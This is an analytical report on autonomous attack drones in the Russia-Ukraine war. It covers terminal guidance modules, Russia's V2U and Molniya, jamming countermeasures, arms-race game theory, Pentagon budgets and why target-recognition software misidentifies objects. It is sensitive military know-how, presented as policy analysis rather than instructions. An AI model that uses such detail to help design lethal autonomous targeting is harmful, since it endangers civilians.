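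A module with this technology from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs around $50 to $100 and contains a camera and a small computer. One algorithm follows the target in the picture while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. The pilot has already decided what to attack, so the drone doesn't need to identify it. Russia's mass-produced Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft, worked this way in the versions covered by CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, tracking contrast and movement without classifying objects. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, said such drones could home in on a target after losing their signal but could not tell targets apart on their own.

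Bondar's study of Ukraine reports that this guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The numbers come from interviews, and several people from different military organisations and companies confirmed them. That is weaker evidence than a trial in which similar crews attack similar targets with and without the software. Some of those companies also have an interest in a high figure.

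The figures are plausible, though less precise than they look. The study reports that guided strikes are three to four times as likely to succeed, but its own ranges imply anything from 3.5 times (70/20) to 8 times (80/10). Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software, so guided strikes are only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed as theirs. The definition of success is also fairly generous, since it counts a hit anywhere on a tank or trench, not just at its weakest point.

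The saving in drones is still large. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, a crew needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit, or about 7 at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. These averages are close to the study's figures of eight or nine drones in the past and often one or two now. Soldiers can learn to use the guidance in less than a day.

Technicians who work with these weapons were less enthusiastic. They told The New York Times that the weapons were brittle, limited and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Both accounts can be true, because a good pilot with a clear picture may well beat the software but loses that advantage when the picture disappears.

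The distance over which software guides a drone affects human control as well as accuracy. Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could at first guide a drone over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 over the last 2,000. At 20 metres per second, this increases the time between the pilot's choice and the impact from 20 to 100 seconds, long enough for an ambulance to pull up next to a targeted truck. In a demonstration, a test pilot repeatedly let the software chase a moving car and took back control just before impact. He could do this because nobody was jamming him. The test was also made easier by daylight, low speeds and a single car in clear view.

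Last-stretch guidance has spread quickly but has not replaced ordinary piloting. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules, but fully piloted drones were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. In June, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reported that people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand until the last part of the attack. In August, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) described growing Ukrainian use of drones that can finish a mission after jamming cuts off the operator.

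### Searching for a target

If the link fails before the pilot has seen a target, the drone has nothing to lock on to and must either abort its mission or search for a target on its own. Russia's V2U is the best-documented drone built to search on its own.

Ukrainian military intelligence first spotted Russia's V2U drone at an event in Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). In June 2025 the agency published its findings from captured V2Us and said their key feature was the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone had a camera, a single satellite navigation receiver and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run image recognition.

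But those early drones also had a radio link. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile carrier, and United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* says operators could use it to fly the drone manually. According to the CSIS study of Russia, drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communications.

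The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could steer the later drones after launch, but like the missing antenna in Zaporizhzhia, it doesn't prove that the drones chose their own targets. The software is better evidence of that. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an open-source neural network that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it with a category. A drone doesn't need such a network to follow a route over stored terrain. However, the study also says that the V2U recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which fits poorly with a program that assigns categories. The study concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems about right.

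Claims about how V2Us behave in groups are weaker. V2Us fly in formations of six or seven, and painted markings on their wings may let them recognise one another by camera, though the study presents this as an inference. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. The study states more confidently that they selected their targets autonomously and decided as a group. However, V2Us still carried modems the following month, so an operator may have redirected the seven.

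In 2026 Russia put similar abilities into the much cheaper Molniya, which originally cost about $300. On 3 July, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reported mass use of an autonomous version in Zaporizhzhia. Three days later, a drone attack there killed three civilians. The drone that killed them flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the computers from other drones in the wreckage showed its Jetson Orin. Nvidia says it does not sell them in Russia, though resellers offer them widely.

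The number of these drones Russia uses is much less certain. The claim of mass use comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert known as "Flash" who advises President Zelensky on technology. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites his earlier count of 30 to 50 V2U flights a day in May 2025. He also examined the intercepted drone that neither sent nor received signals, described in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. In September 2026 he said that Russia was using AI on the Molniya along the entire front, and that V2Us had attacked gas stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He is well placed to know, but several apparently separate reports rest on one man's observations. The wreckage supports his account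 of the technology but is little evidence of how widely Russia uses it.

Ukraine is moving in the same direction. Meduza reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) says that the Bumblebee can pick out a particular target from a stored set and attack it with or without a pilot, even under jamming. By early 2025 the Ukrainian company ZIR was working on drones that would search a specified zone and attack without communication. Its software could label infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans.

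### Ways to keep the pilot connected

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable as light, so there is no radio link to jam, and the pilot can watch and break off the attack until impact. Both sides in Ukraine use such drones. The cable's weight means the drone can carry less explosive and fly for less time, and its length limits the drone's range. The cable can also snag or break. War Room (2025), a publication of the US Army War College, reported that countermeasures were already in development. Fibre is still the best of the alternatives where the distance is short enough, because the pilot still makes every decision.

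A relay drone passes radio signals between the pilot and the attacking drone. Bondar points out in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* that the same small aircraft that carries a bomb can serve as a relay with different equipment. A relay flying high enough can get signals past a hill or the horizon, but it helps less against a jammer next to the target. If the relay in the earlier example is 1 kilometre from the attacking drone and transmits with the pilot's power, the jammer's signal is 16 times as strong as the relay's, instead of 1,600 times as strong as the pilot's. That is a great improvement, but the jammer may still drown out the relay. The crew also needs a second aircraft, which the enemy can shoot down.

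Carrier drones solve only the problem of range. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian Orlan reconnaissance aircraft that carry small piloted drones towards Ukrainian supply routes and release them there. Ukraine reported shooting down an Orlan carrying two of them in August 2025. Being carried saves the small drones' batteries for the attack, but their pilots still need a link to them, and it has to cover a longer distance.

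Splitting the work between aircraft can also help. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine, first against seven powerful jammers at a range and then in combat. Using software that worked out its position without satellite navigation, the V-BAT found a Russian air defence battery and sent back the coordinates, and Ukrainian forces then struck the battery with rockets. Autonomous navigation can get a sensor to a heavily jammed area while people still choose the target. This takes an expensive aircraft and a link good enough to send back what it finds, and the target must stay put until the rockets arrive.

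### What people must decide before launch

Jamming makes it hard to keep a human on the loop. A drone needs autonomy to overcome jamming only when its link fails, and by then the supervisor can no longer stop an attack. VGI-9 has this problem during its final dive, which the pilot can adjust only while the signal holds.

People can sometimes still watch an attack that they can no longer stop, as Lipa's crew did at Borysivka, where a second drone filmed the explosion.

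Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the drone will do when it loses contact. A cheap jammer can defeat a drone that always breaks off, but if the drone always continues, nobody can correct a mistake. A sensible compromise lets it continue only if a person has already locked it on to a particular object. This is roughly how last-stretch guidance works, and it deals with the portable jammers that defeat so many attacks. It does not help when the pilot loses the link long before the target comes into view, so there will be pressure to let drones search for targets themselves.

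When a drone searches for a target without a pilot, its instructions have to cover everything the pilot would have noticed on the way. Beskrestnov gives the example of telling a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse that looks like the one in its memory. That order leaves out how far to fly, when to give up and what to do if there are people outside. The operator can fill some of those gaps by limiting the area, the time and the kinds of target, but has to think of those limits before launch.

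Drones also don't always need to search for their targets. The gas station in Zaporizhzhia was a fixed target, and the Russian operator knew where it was. With stored images of the area, the operator could have marked an exact point for the drone to hit. Recognising tanks probably helps the drone correct small navigation errors in the last few hundred metres, but it also lets the software choose any object it labels as a tank. Searching makes more sense against a rocket launcher that has moved since a reconnaissance drone last saw it, but the operator then knows much less about where the attack will happen and who will be nearby.

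## How rivalry spreads autonomous weapons, and where the argument for them stops

Governments may also want autonomous weapons because a rival may be building them. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines "are able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad", as Scharre (2021) recalls in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Work did not want machines to decide whom to kill. But according to Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, he conceded that a competitor more willing to hand over such decisions might force the country to reconsider. Hegseth, in remarks quoted by Lawfare, called military AI a race and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

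Political scientists call this a security dilemma. A state arms to make itself safer, its neighbours become less safe and arm in reply, and everyone may end up worse off. The problem is especially bad with autonomous weapons because they are hard to compare. An intelligence service cannot judge a rival's algorithms the way it counts tanks. Altmann and Sauer point out that the only difference between a remotely flown drone and an autonomous one may be a checkbox on a screen, so the two can look identical from outside.

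Governments may judge a rival's abilities by their own. In 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research, doubted that human-directed weapons could deal with 103 drones at once, the Center for Public Integrity reported. The Pentagon had itself demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones in 2016.

### When restraint can last

A simple game shows when "they will build them, so we must" is sound reasoning. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to field an autonomous weapon or hold back. The scores are invented:

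- If both hold back, each scores 0.
- If only one state fields a perfectly reliable weapon, it gains 10 and its rival loses 20. The loss is larger because a state that is content with its borders has more to lose from defeat than to gain from victory.
- Fielding the weapon costs 6, which covers money, accidents and weaker control over the use of force.
- If both field it, the advantages cancel out and each state is left with the cost of 6.

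A weapon that often fails gives less of an advantage. If it works a fraction *r* of the time, a state that fields it alone scores 10*r* − 6, and its rival scores −20*r*. The table below shows the scores for a weapon that works 80% of the time, with A's first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −16, 2 |
| **A fields** | 2, −16 | −6, −6 |

If B holds back, A does better by fielding (2 instead of 0). If B fields, A still does better by fielding (−6 instead of −16). B faces the same choice, so both field and score −6, although each would have scored 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone cannot solve it, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint gains by fielding.

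If the weapon works only 50% of the time, the scores change.

| | B holds back | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A fields** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Fielding alone now brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 6, so if both states hold back, neither has a reason to change. But if B fields the weapon, A still does better to field it too, scoring −6 rather than −10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but will chase hares if they doubt each other. Mutual restraint and mutual fielding are both stable, and which one results depends on trust. With these scores, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 80%. If the weapon works 40% of the time, a chance above 50% is enough.

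The game is a prisoner's dilemma when reliability is above the cost divided by the gain, here 6/10 or 60%. When reliability is below the cost divided by the loss, here 6/20 or 30%, a state should hold back even if its rival fields the weapon. Between 30% and 60%, the game is a stag hunt.

States act on how reliable they believe a weapon is, and they may be wrong. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes mainly about nuclear weapons, but his account of new technology applies here too. Users tend to overestimate how well a technology works at first, and may later trust it too little. Suppose both governments believe that a weapon works 80% of the time when the true figure is 50%. They will both field it and score −6, when they could have trusted each other and scored 0.

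The two states may also differ in how much they mind accidents and civilian deaths. If B puts that harm at only 2, it gains by fielding a weapon that works half the time, whatever A does. A then loses 10 by holding back and 6 by fielding, so it fields too. This is Work's worry, and it is reasonable at that level of reliability, since a single reckless state is enough to end restraint. If the weapon works only a quarter of the time, B still fields it, but A does better to hold back, losing 5 instead of the 6 it would lose by copying B.

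The game leaves out that real states meet repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and punish states that abandon it, provided they can see what the other side has fielded. The game also assumes that one side's weapons cancel out the other's, which is often untrue of offensive weapons.

### What researchers expect

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons will spread easily and start a destabilising arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and a large state programme, autonomous weapons need sensors and computers from civilian markets, plus software that people can copy or steal. Russia's V2U, built around a commercial Nvidia computer, is good evidence that such weapons can spread easily.

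They also expect a stronger temptation to strike first, because an attacker with cheap swarms risks none of its own soldiers and is hard to stop. The evidence for this is weaker. Ukraine stops most of the drones in raids of several hundred, though few of those drones cooperate as a swarm would. Altmann and Sauer note that the dangers of escalation they describe, including accidental escalation between machines, arise only when both sides have such weapons. A state that fields autonomous weapons to match its rival may therefore gain some protection while creating the conditions for escalation.

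Michael Horowitz is more cautious in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which he concentrates on the weapons' speed and the loss of human control. Grauer (2020) explains in *Article Review 137* that Horowitz thinks uncertainty can lead states to race, because they fear what others are developing, or officers to hold back, because they distrust unproven weapons. A state may be tempted by the weapons' speed to strike first, but it may also hesitate if it doubts its own weapons and cannot predict how the enemy's will respond. Horowitz expected little disruption in peacetime in the short term and was less sure about the long term. In the game's terms, officers' distrust keeps states in the stag hunt, and that distrust will fade as the weapons improve.

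Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the work on its first autonomous weapons policy, objects to the phrase "arms race". He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires at least two rivals to raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year, and in an arms race it grows by more than 10%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use the technology best.

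The latest American budget request looks more like an arms race. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, 44% more than Congress enacted for 2026. About $54.6 billion of this, or 3.8%, was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that develops and buys drones and autonomous systems. That share isn't strictly comparable with Scharre's, because it covers aircraft as well as AI. The request still doesn't meet Wallace's definition, because the money hasn't been spent yet, most of the increase has nothing to do with autonomy, and an arms race requires a rival whose budget is growing in response.

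Inflated figures make the race look more advanced than it is. An essay in The Forge, an Australian military journal, claims that China spent an estimated $242 billion on AI in 2022, but a table in the same essay gives $242.4 billion as China's entire defence budget.

Scharre worries that talk of a race will lead armed forces to cut corners on testing, as the American V-22 Osprey programme did under schedule pressure. The programme carried out 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) similarly argues that security competition pushes states to deploy a technology during its "break-in period", just after it appears, when mistakes are most likely. Rushing partly defeats its own purpose, because a badly tested weapon gives its owner less of the advantage they rushed to gain.

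A competition can also leave both sides with a harmful weapon and no lasting advantage. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. The gas increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

### Whether autonomy favours attack or defence

If autonomy mainly helps defenders, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours and loses less when a rival fields autonomous weapons first. If autonomy mainly helps attackers, every government has more to fear from waiting.

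Zachary Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that whether autonomous weapons favour attack or defence depends on how they are used. Swarms can overwhelm air defences, but autonomy can also improve those defences. He suggests that unreliability favours the defender, who knows the ground and can change it to confuse the attacker's machines. Defensive weapons may also be cheaper because many of them do not have to move. But a government that risks machines instead of soldiers may find it easier to start a war.

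Kallenborn's best example of unreliability is the Uran-9, an unmanned Russian combat vehicle that performed badly in Syria. It had trouble spotting enemies more than about 2 kilometres away and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving. Its remote control also had a much shorter range than expected, so some of the vehicle's failures were unrelated to autonomy.

The balance between attack and defence may change as both sides build more weapons. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used a formal model to study cyber weapons and found that a build-up helps attackers at first and defenders later. According to Grauer, they think drone swarms could follow the same pattern. Suppose a city has ten approaches and five defensive posts, each able to stop 50 drones. An attacker can send 20 drones along an unguarded approach, and all of them will arrive. If both sides double their forces, the city has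 a post on every approach, so there are no gaps left to exploit and it can stop all 40 drones. But if each post could stop only 10 drones, an attacker who sent all 40 along one approach would still get 30 through.

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that drones can help both defenders and attackers. Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seem to help keep the front line static, because troops cannot gather for an assault without being seen. At sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive boats and sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. People remotely controlled most of the drones Scharre was describing, so these results are better evidence about cheap unmanned weapons than about autonomy.

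### Money requested and weapons fielded

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as an effort to bring the military's drone operations together. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for the command's initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

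Congress must authorise any new combatant command. The idea has some support there: the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would create a similar command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

Despite the command's name, its approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An unmanned weapon may have a remote pilot who makes every decision, so it is unclear from the mission how many of the weapons will choose their own targets. Hegseth named the project to set up the command after the 1415 Battle of Agincourt. English longbows beat a larger French army there, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

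The autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to Trimble in *Debrief*. The request for 2027 was more than 240 times as large, but that money is much less certain than the headlines suggest. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that most of it depended on reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Congress has funded defence this way before; the U.S. government's *Budget 2027* counts $151.5 billion in defence money from an earlier tax law.

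This time Congress has been reluctant. By August, none of its spending bills included the $350 billion the administration wanted through reconciliation, and Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) listed the $54.6 billion requested for the group among the biggest losses. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the group $1 billion, according to the *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. This is less than 2% of the request but more than four times what the group started with.

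In October Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through a reconciliation bill (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The command's start-up money depends on the same bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

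The Pentagon may find some of the money elsewhere. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that senators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into the regular budget and prioritized drones, munitions and the Golden Dome missile defence project. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has also suggested giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Even if fully funded, the request would pay for weapons that don't exist yet, so the request is a poor measure of what American units can do now.

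Evidence about China mostly concerns spending and plans. The Forge's table, which comes from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, puts Chinese military research on AI at $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year, based on data from 2020. It puts the American figure at $0.8 billion to about $2.5 billion. Speakers at the 2018 conference where Griffin mentioned his 103 drones also discussed a display of 1,180 drones by the Chinese company EHang, but a commercial display doesn't show that an army can find and attack targets with a swarm. China has good reason to hide what it has fielded, so it may have much more than this evidence shows.

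The evidence about Russia is better because Ukraine has recovered wreckage. The V2U and the newer Molniya drones strongly suggest that Russia has fielded weapons that choose their own targets, but they don't show how many. The best evidence of a rival using these weapons therefore comes from Russia, although American officials who speak of an AI race usually mean China. Russia builds the weapons with smuggled or resold commercial computers, so a state doesn't need a very large budget to field them. Having such a budget also doesn't prove that a state has fielded them.

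### From "the enemy has AI" to "we need autonomous weapons"

Even good evidence that an enemy has military AI doesn't show that a state needs autonomous weapons. The AI must also give the enemy an ability that matters in battle, an autonomous weapon must reduce the harm from that ability, and it must do so better than the alternatives after counting the weapon's own risks.

Much military AI isn't a weapon. If an enemy uses software to find an army's vehicles in satellite images, the obvious response is to hide the vehicles, move them or put out decoys. A drone that searches for targets on its own doesn't make them harder to see.

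The claim that an autonomous weapon would reduce the harm is most doubtful when the weapon is for attack. A Ukrainian searching drone could not have saved the three people at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, because it would have been looking for Russian targets when the Russian drone arrived. An automatic gun or an interceptor might have helped. In the game above, A's weapons cancelled out B's. If A's weapon doesn't cancel out B's and works only half the time, A still loses 10, gains 5 from its own attacks and bears the weapon's cost of 6. Its total is −11, slightly worse than the −10 it would have scored by holding back. At 80% reliability, A would do better to field the weapon, so a good enough offensive weapon can be worth having. But its value then comes from what it does to the enemy, so the enemy's AI is no longer the reason to field it.

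A state can often deter an enemy without matching its autonomous weapons, though supporters could cite deterrence as a reason to match them. Deterrence requires a threat of serious harm, which a state can often make with weapons that people aim. Ukraine has hit Russian oil refineries with long-range drones whose targets people chose before launch.

### Answers that need no autonomous weapon

Defenders have several other ways to deal with an enemy's AI, and each leaves something uncovered.

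One jammer can affect many drones at once, but jamming gives the enemy a reason to build drones that need no radio link. Jamming therefore becomes less useful as autonomy spreads, and a defender who relies on it alone will be worst prepared for autonomous weapons.

Decoys become more useful as the enemy relies more on software. If a real rocket launcher stands among four dummies that the software can't tell from it, a single drone has a 20% chance of choosing the real one, and the attacker needs five drones to be sure of hitting it. The Forge's essay recommends this general approach for Australia, which cannot outspend China but could exploit AI's dependence on data and predictable behaviour. But the enemy can retrain the software after seeing the dummies. Decoys cannot hide a power station whose coordinates the enemy already knows, and a dummy near houses may draw an attack on the residents.

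Nets, cages and concrete walls work no matter who or what steers the drone, and they need no decision during the attack. Altmann and Sauer mention nets and fences as possible defences against both remotely controlled and autonomous drones, though they had no test results. A net can protect a road, a gun position or a fuel tank from a small drone, but it cannot cover an advancing company. A heavy warhead can destroy both the net and whatever is behind it, and a second drone can fly through the hole the first one made.

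Cheap guns can shoot down drones that jamming doesn't affect, and a person can aim them, but their range is short. The hypothetical gun that could destroy 10 propeller drones in one raid could stop only 3 jet-powered ones, because the faster drones cross its range in 10 seconds. Protecting a whole city against jet-powered drones this way would take a very large number of guns and crews. Interceptor drones reach further, but they must be fast enough to catch the target.

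Strikes on launch sites, factories and depots can destroy many drones before they take off. People can plan these strikes over days and check each target, so they don't need a weapon that chooses its own targets. However, a state needs long-range weapons and good intelligence to carry out the strikes, and the enemy can scatter its stocks. Small drones need no fixed site, because a crew can launch them from a field or the back of a van. Attacking launch sites before a war has begun would also start the war.

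These measures work better together. If three layers each stop half of what reaches them, 12 or 13 of every 100 drones get through. That figure assumes the layers fail independently, and they often don't. For example, a fast jet drone that navigates by camera is harder for guns, interceptors and jammers to stop. Some attacks will get through every slower layer, and an automatic gun that fires at objects in the last few seconds is a sensible defence against those.

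The best remaining case for an offensive autonomous weapon is attacking a mobile launcher deep in jammed territory, which may be gone before people can strike it. Nets and guns at home work only against what the launcher has already fired. A drone that could search a small area and recognise the launcher could attack it when none of the other measures can. Whether the drone would be worth using depends on how often it would attack the launcher and how often it would instead attack a fuel truck of about the same size.

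## How units choose wrong targets and set off one another

A searching drone may attack a fuel truck instead of a rocket launcher because its software works only from sensor measurements. A camera image is a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each point. Target recognition software passes this grid through a neural network, a program that engineers have tuned on thousands of labelled pictures. The network produces a list of labelled boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold and treats the rest as real objects. YOLO, the family of networks that the V2U reportedly uses, finds and labels objects in a single pass, so it runs quickly on a small computer. Radar software usually works in two stages, first finding regions that may contain a target and then sorting them into types, according to *Fifty Years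 of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field.

A confidence score measures roughly how well a picture fits the patterns the network learned for a label. That fit can be spurious, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the label has a 90% chance of being right. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment in which networks labelled images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, although people saw only static or wavy lines.

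Lowering a detector's threshold finds more real objects but also more false ones. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that could help find missing people in forests. At a threshold of 0.25, one detector reported about 21 people per image in scenes that contained nobody. Errors also depended on which labels the detectors were given. When three other detectors searched only for "person", 63 to 79% of their false detections overlapped with belongings on the ground. Adding labels for the belongings greatly reduced the errors of several detectors. A weapon that has labels only for military objects may similarly label a harvester or a bus as the nearest military category.

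Distance makes recognition harder. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the software shrinks each picture to 640 pixels across, an 8-metre truck is about 9 pixels long at 500 metres and about 44 at 100 metres. By the time the truck is large enough in the picture to see well, a drone flying at 20 metres per second is only five seconds from hitting it.

### When the field differs from the training pictures

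A network learns from a particular set of pictures, and its performance can fall sharply when the field looks different from them. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, measured this for detectors trained on civilian photographs. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, other research institutes and European defence companies, ran eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames that were not public, so no detector could have seen them in training. The frames showed people, tanks, other armoured vehicles and ordinary cars, some in rain and some in snow.

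The team used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false detections. The best detector scored 29.3. Under a stricter version, in which boxes must fit closely around objects, no detector reached 10 on small objects seen from the air. The large version of YOLOv5, which the V2U reportedly runs, scored 15.4 on the aerial footage. Russia has presumably retrained its copy on military pictures, so the V2U may do much better.

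In the test, a detector could lose points for leaving the gun barrel out of the box it drew around a tank, which hardly matters to someone who wants to find the tank. But the test also put tanks and vans into a single "vehicle" category, so a detector could get full marks without telling them apart.

Retraining helps, though it can cause new errors. One detector's score on the aerial footage rose from 17.5 to 27.1 after the team retrained it on drone pictures of Chinese cities and suburbs, but its score on footage from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9.

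An enemy can change conditions on purpose by using camouflage. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle and tested it on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. Its average precision fell from 86.6 on bare vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones, and to 54.1 on those covered with foliage. Training on pictures to which image-editing AI had added fake camouflage raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. The pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground in which people could still see the vehicles clearly, so the detector's main problem was identifying the kind of vehicle. The kinds included the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, and in Ukraine confusing the two could mean an attack on one's own side.

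Bad weather can cancel most of the benefit of specialised training. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on pictures of 18 kinds of military vehicle covered with artificial rain, snow and bars. With about 80% of the picture hidden, bars lowered one network's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points and rain lowered it by 60.2. Rain breaks up the whole vehicle, while bars leave some parts intact. Retraining the last layer of another network on the military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. But averaged over all levels of snow, from none to complete cover, the retrained network kept only 36% of its accuracy, against 54% before. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 32% after retraining and 30% before, so a gain of 32 points on clear pictures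 shrinks to about 2 points in snow. The artificial snow was just grey dots on a photograph, so the exact numbers mean little, but an army that tested only on clear pictures would badly overestimate the improvement.

Smoke and dust also hide parts of a vehicle, and battle damage changes its shape. A tank that has lost its turret may no longer match the training pictures. A burnt-out tank that still has its turret may match them perfectly, and the drone will then be wasted on a wreck or hit the medics beside it. The label doesn't indicate whether the crew is alive, has surrendered or has left.

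### Decoys and disguises

An enemy can camouflage real targets and put out dummies. Dummies are much older than AI and fool people too, but a neural network may also fail to distinguish two objects that look completely different to a person. A trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software.

Hiding a target seems easier than disguising it as something harmless. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested disguises for unmanned boats against camera-based detectors. The disguises hid some boats from the software but never made it label a hostile boat as harmless in 420 attempts. The test used only a few dozen images and one kind of disguise.

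Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can have the opposite weakness. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) put such models in charge of simulated drones defending an area against other AI-controlled drones. Over five simulated battles, each team with a cheap model lost three to five defenders to collisions with birds or civilian drones, while teams with a stronger model lost none. Yet when the intruders were disguised as something harmless, both models often stopped pursuing them. A one-sentence warning in the instructions reduced the problem considerably, but the defending side can only warn about disguises it has thought of. The simulation used clean reference pictures and paused while the models worked out their answers, so its results are weak evidence of how real drones would perform.

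### Why an accurate system can be wrong half the time

Even without deception, a system that labels nearly everything correctly can attack the wrong object about half the time. Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military. If its software finds 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag 19 military objects and about 20 others.

- It flags 19 of the 20 military objects (95% of 20).
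- It also flags about 20 of the 980 civilian objects (2% of 980).
- It therefore has about 39 targets, and half of them are civilian.

The software labels almost 98% of the 1,000 objects correctly because most of them are civilian and most of those are easy to dismiss. But a commander needs to know what share of the flagged objects were wrongly flagged. Engineers call this the false discovery rate, and *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses it for drone detectors alongside the share of real targets they miss. The rate depends heavily on how common targets are, so the same software can have different rates in different places.

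| Military objects per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged objects that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 91% |

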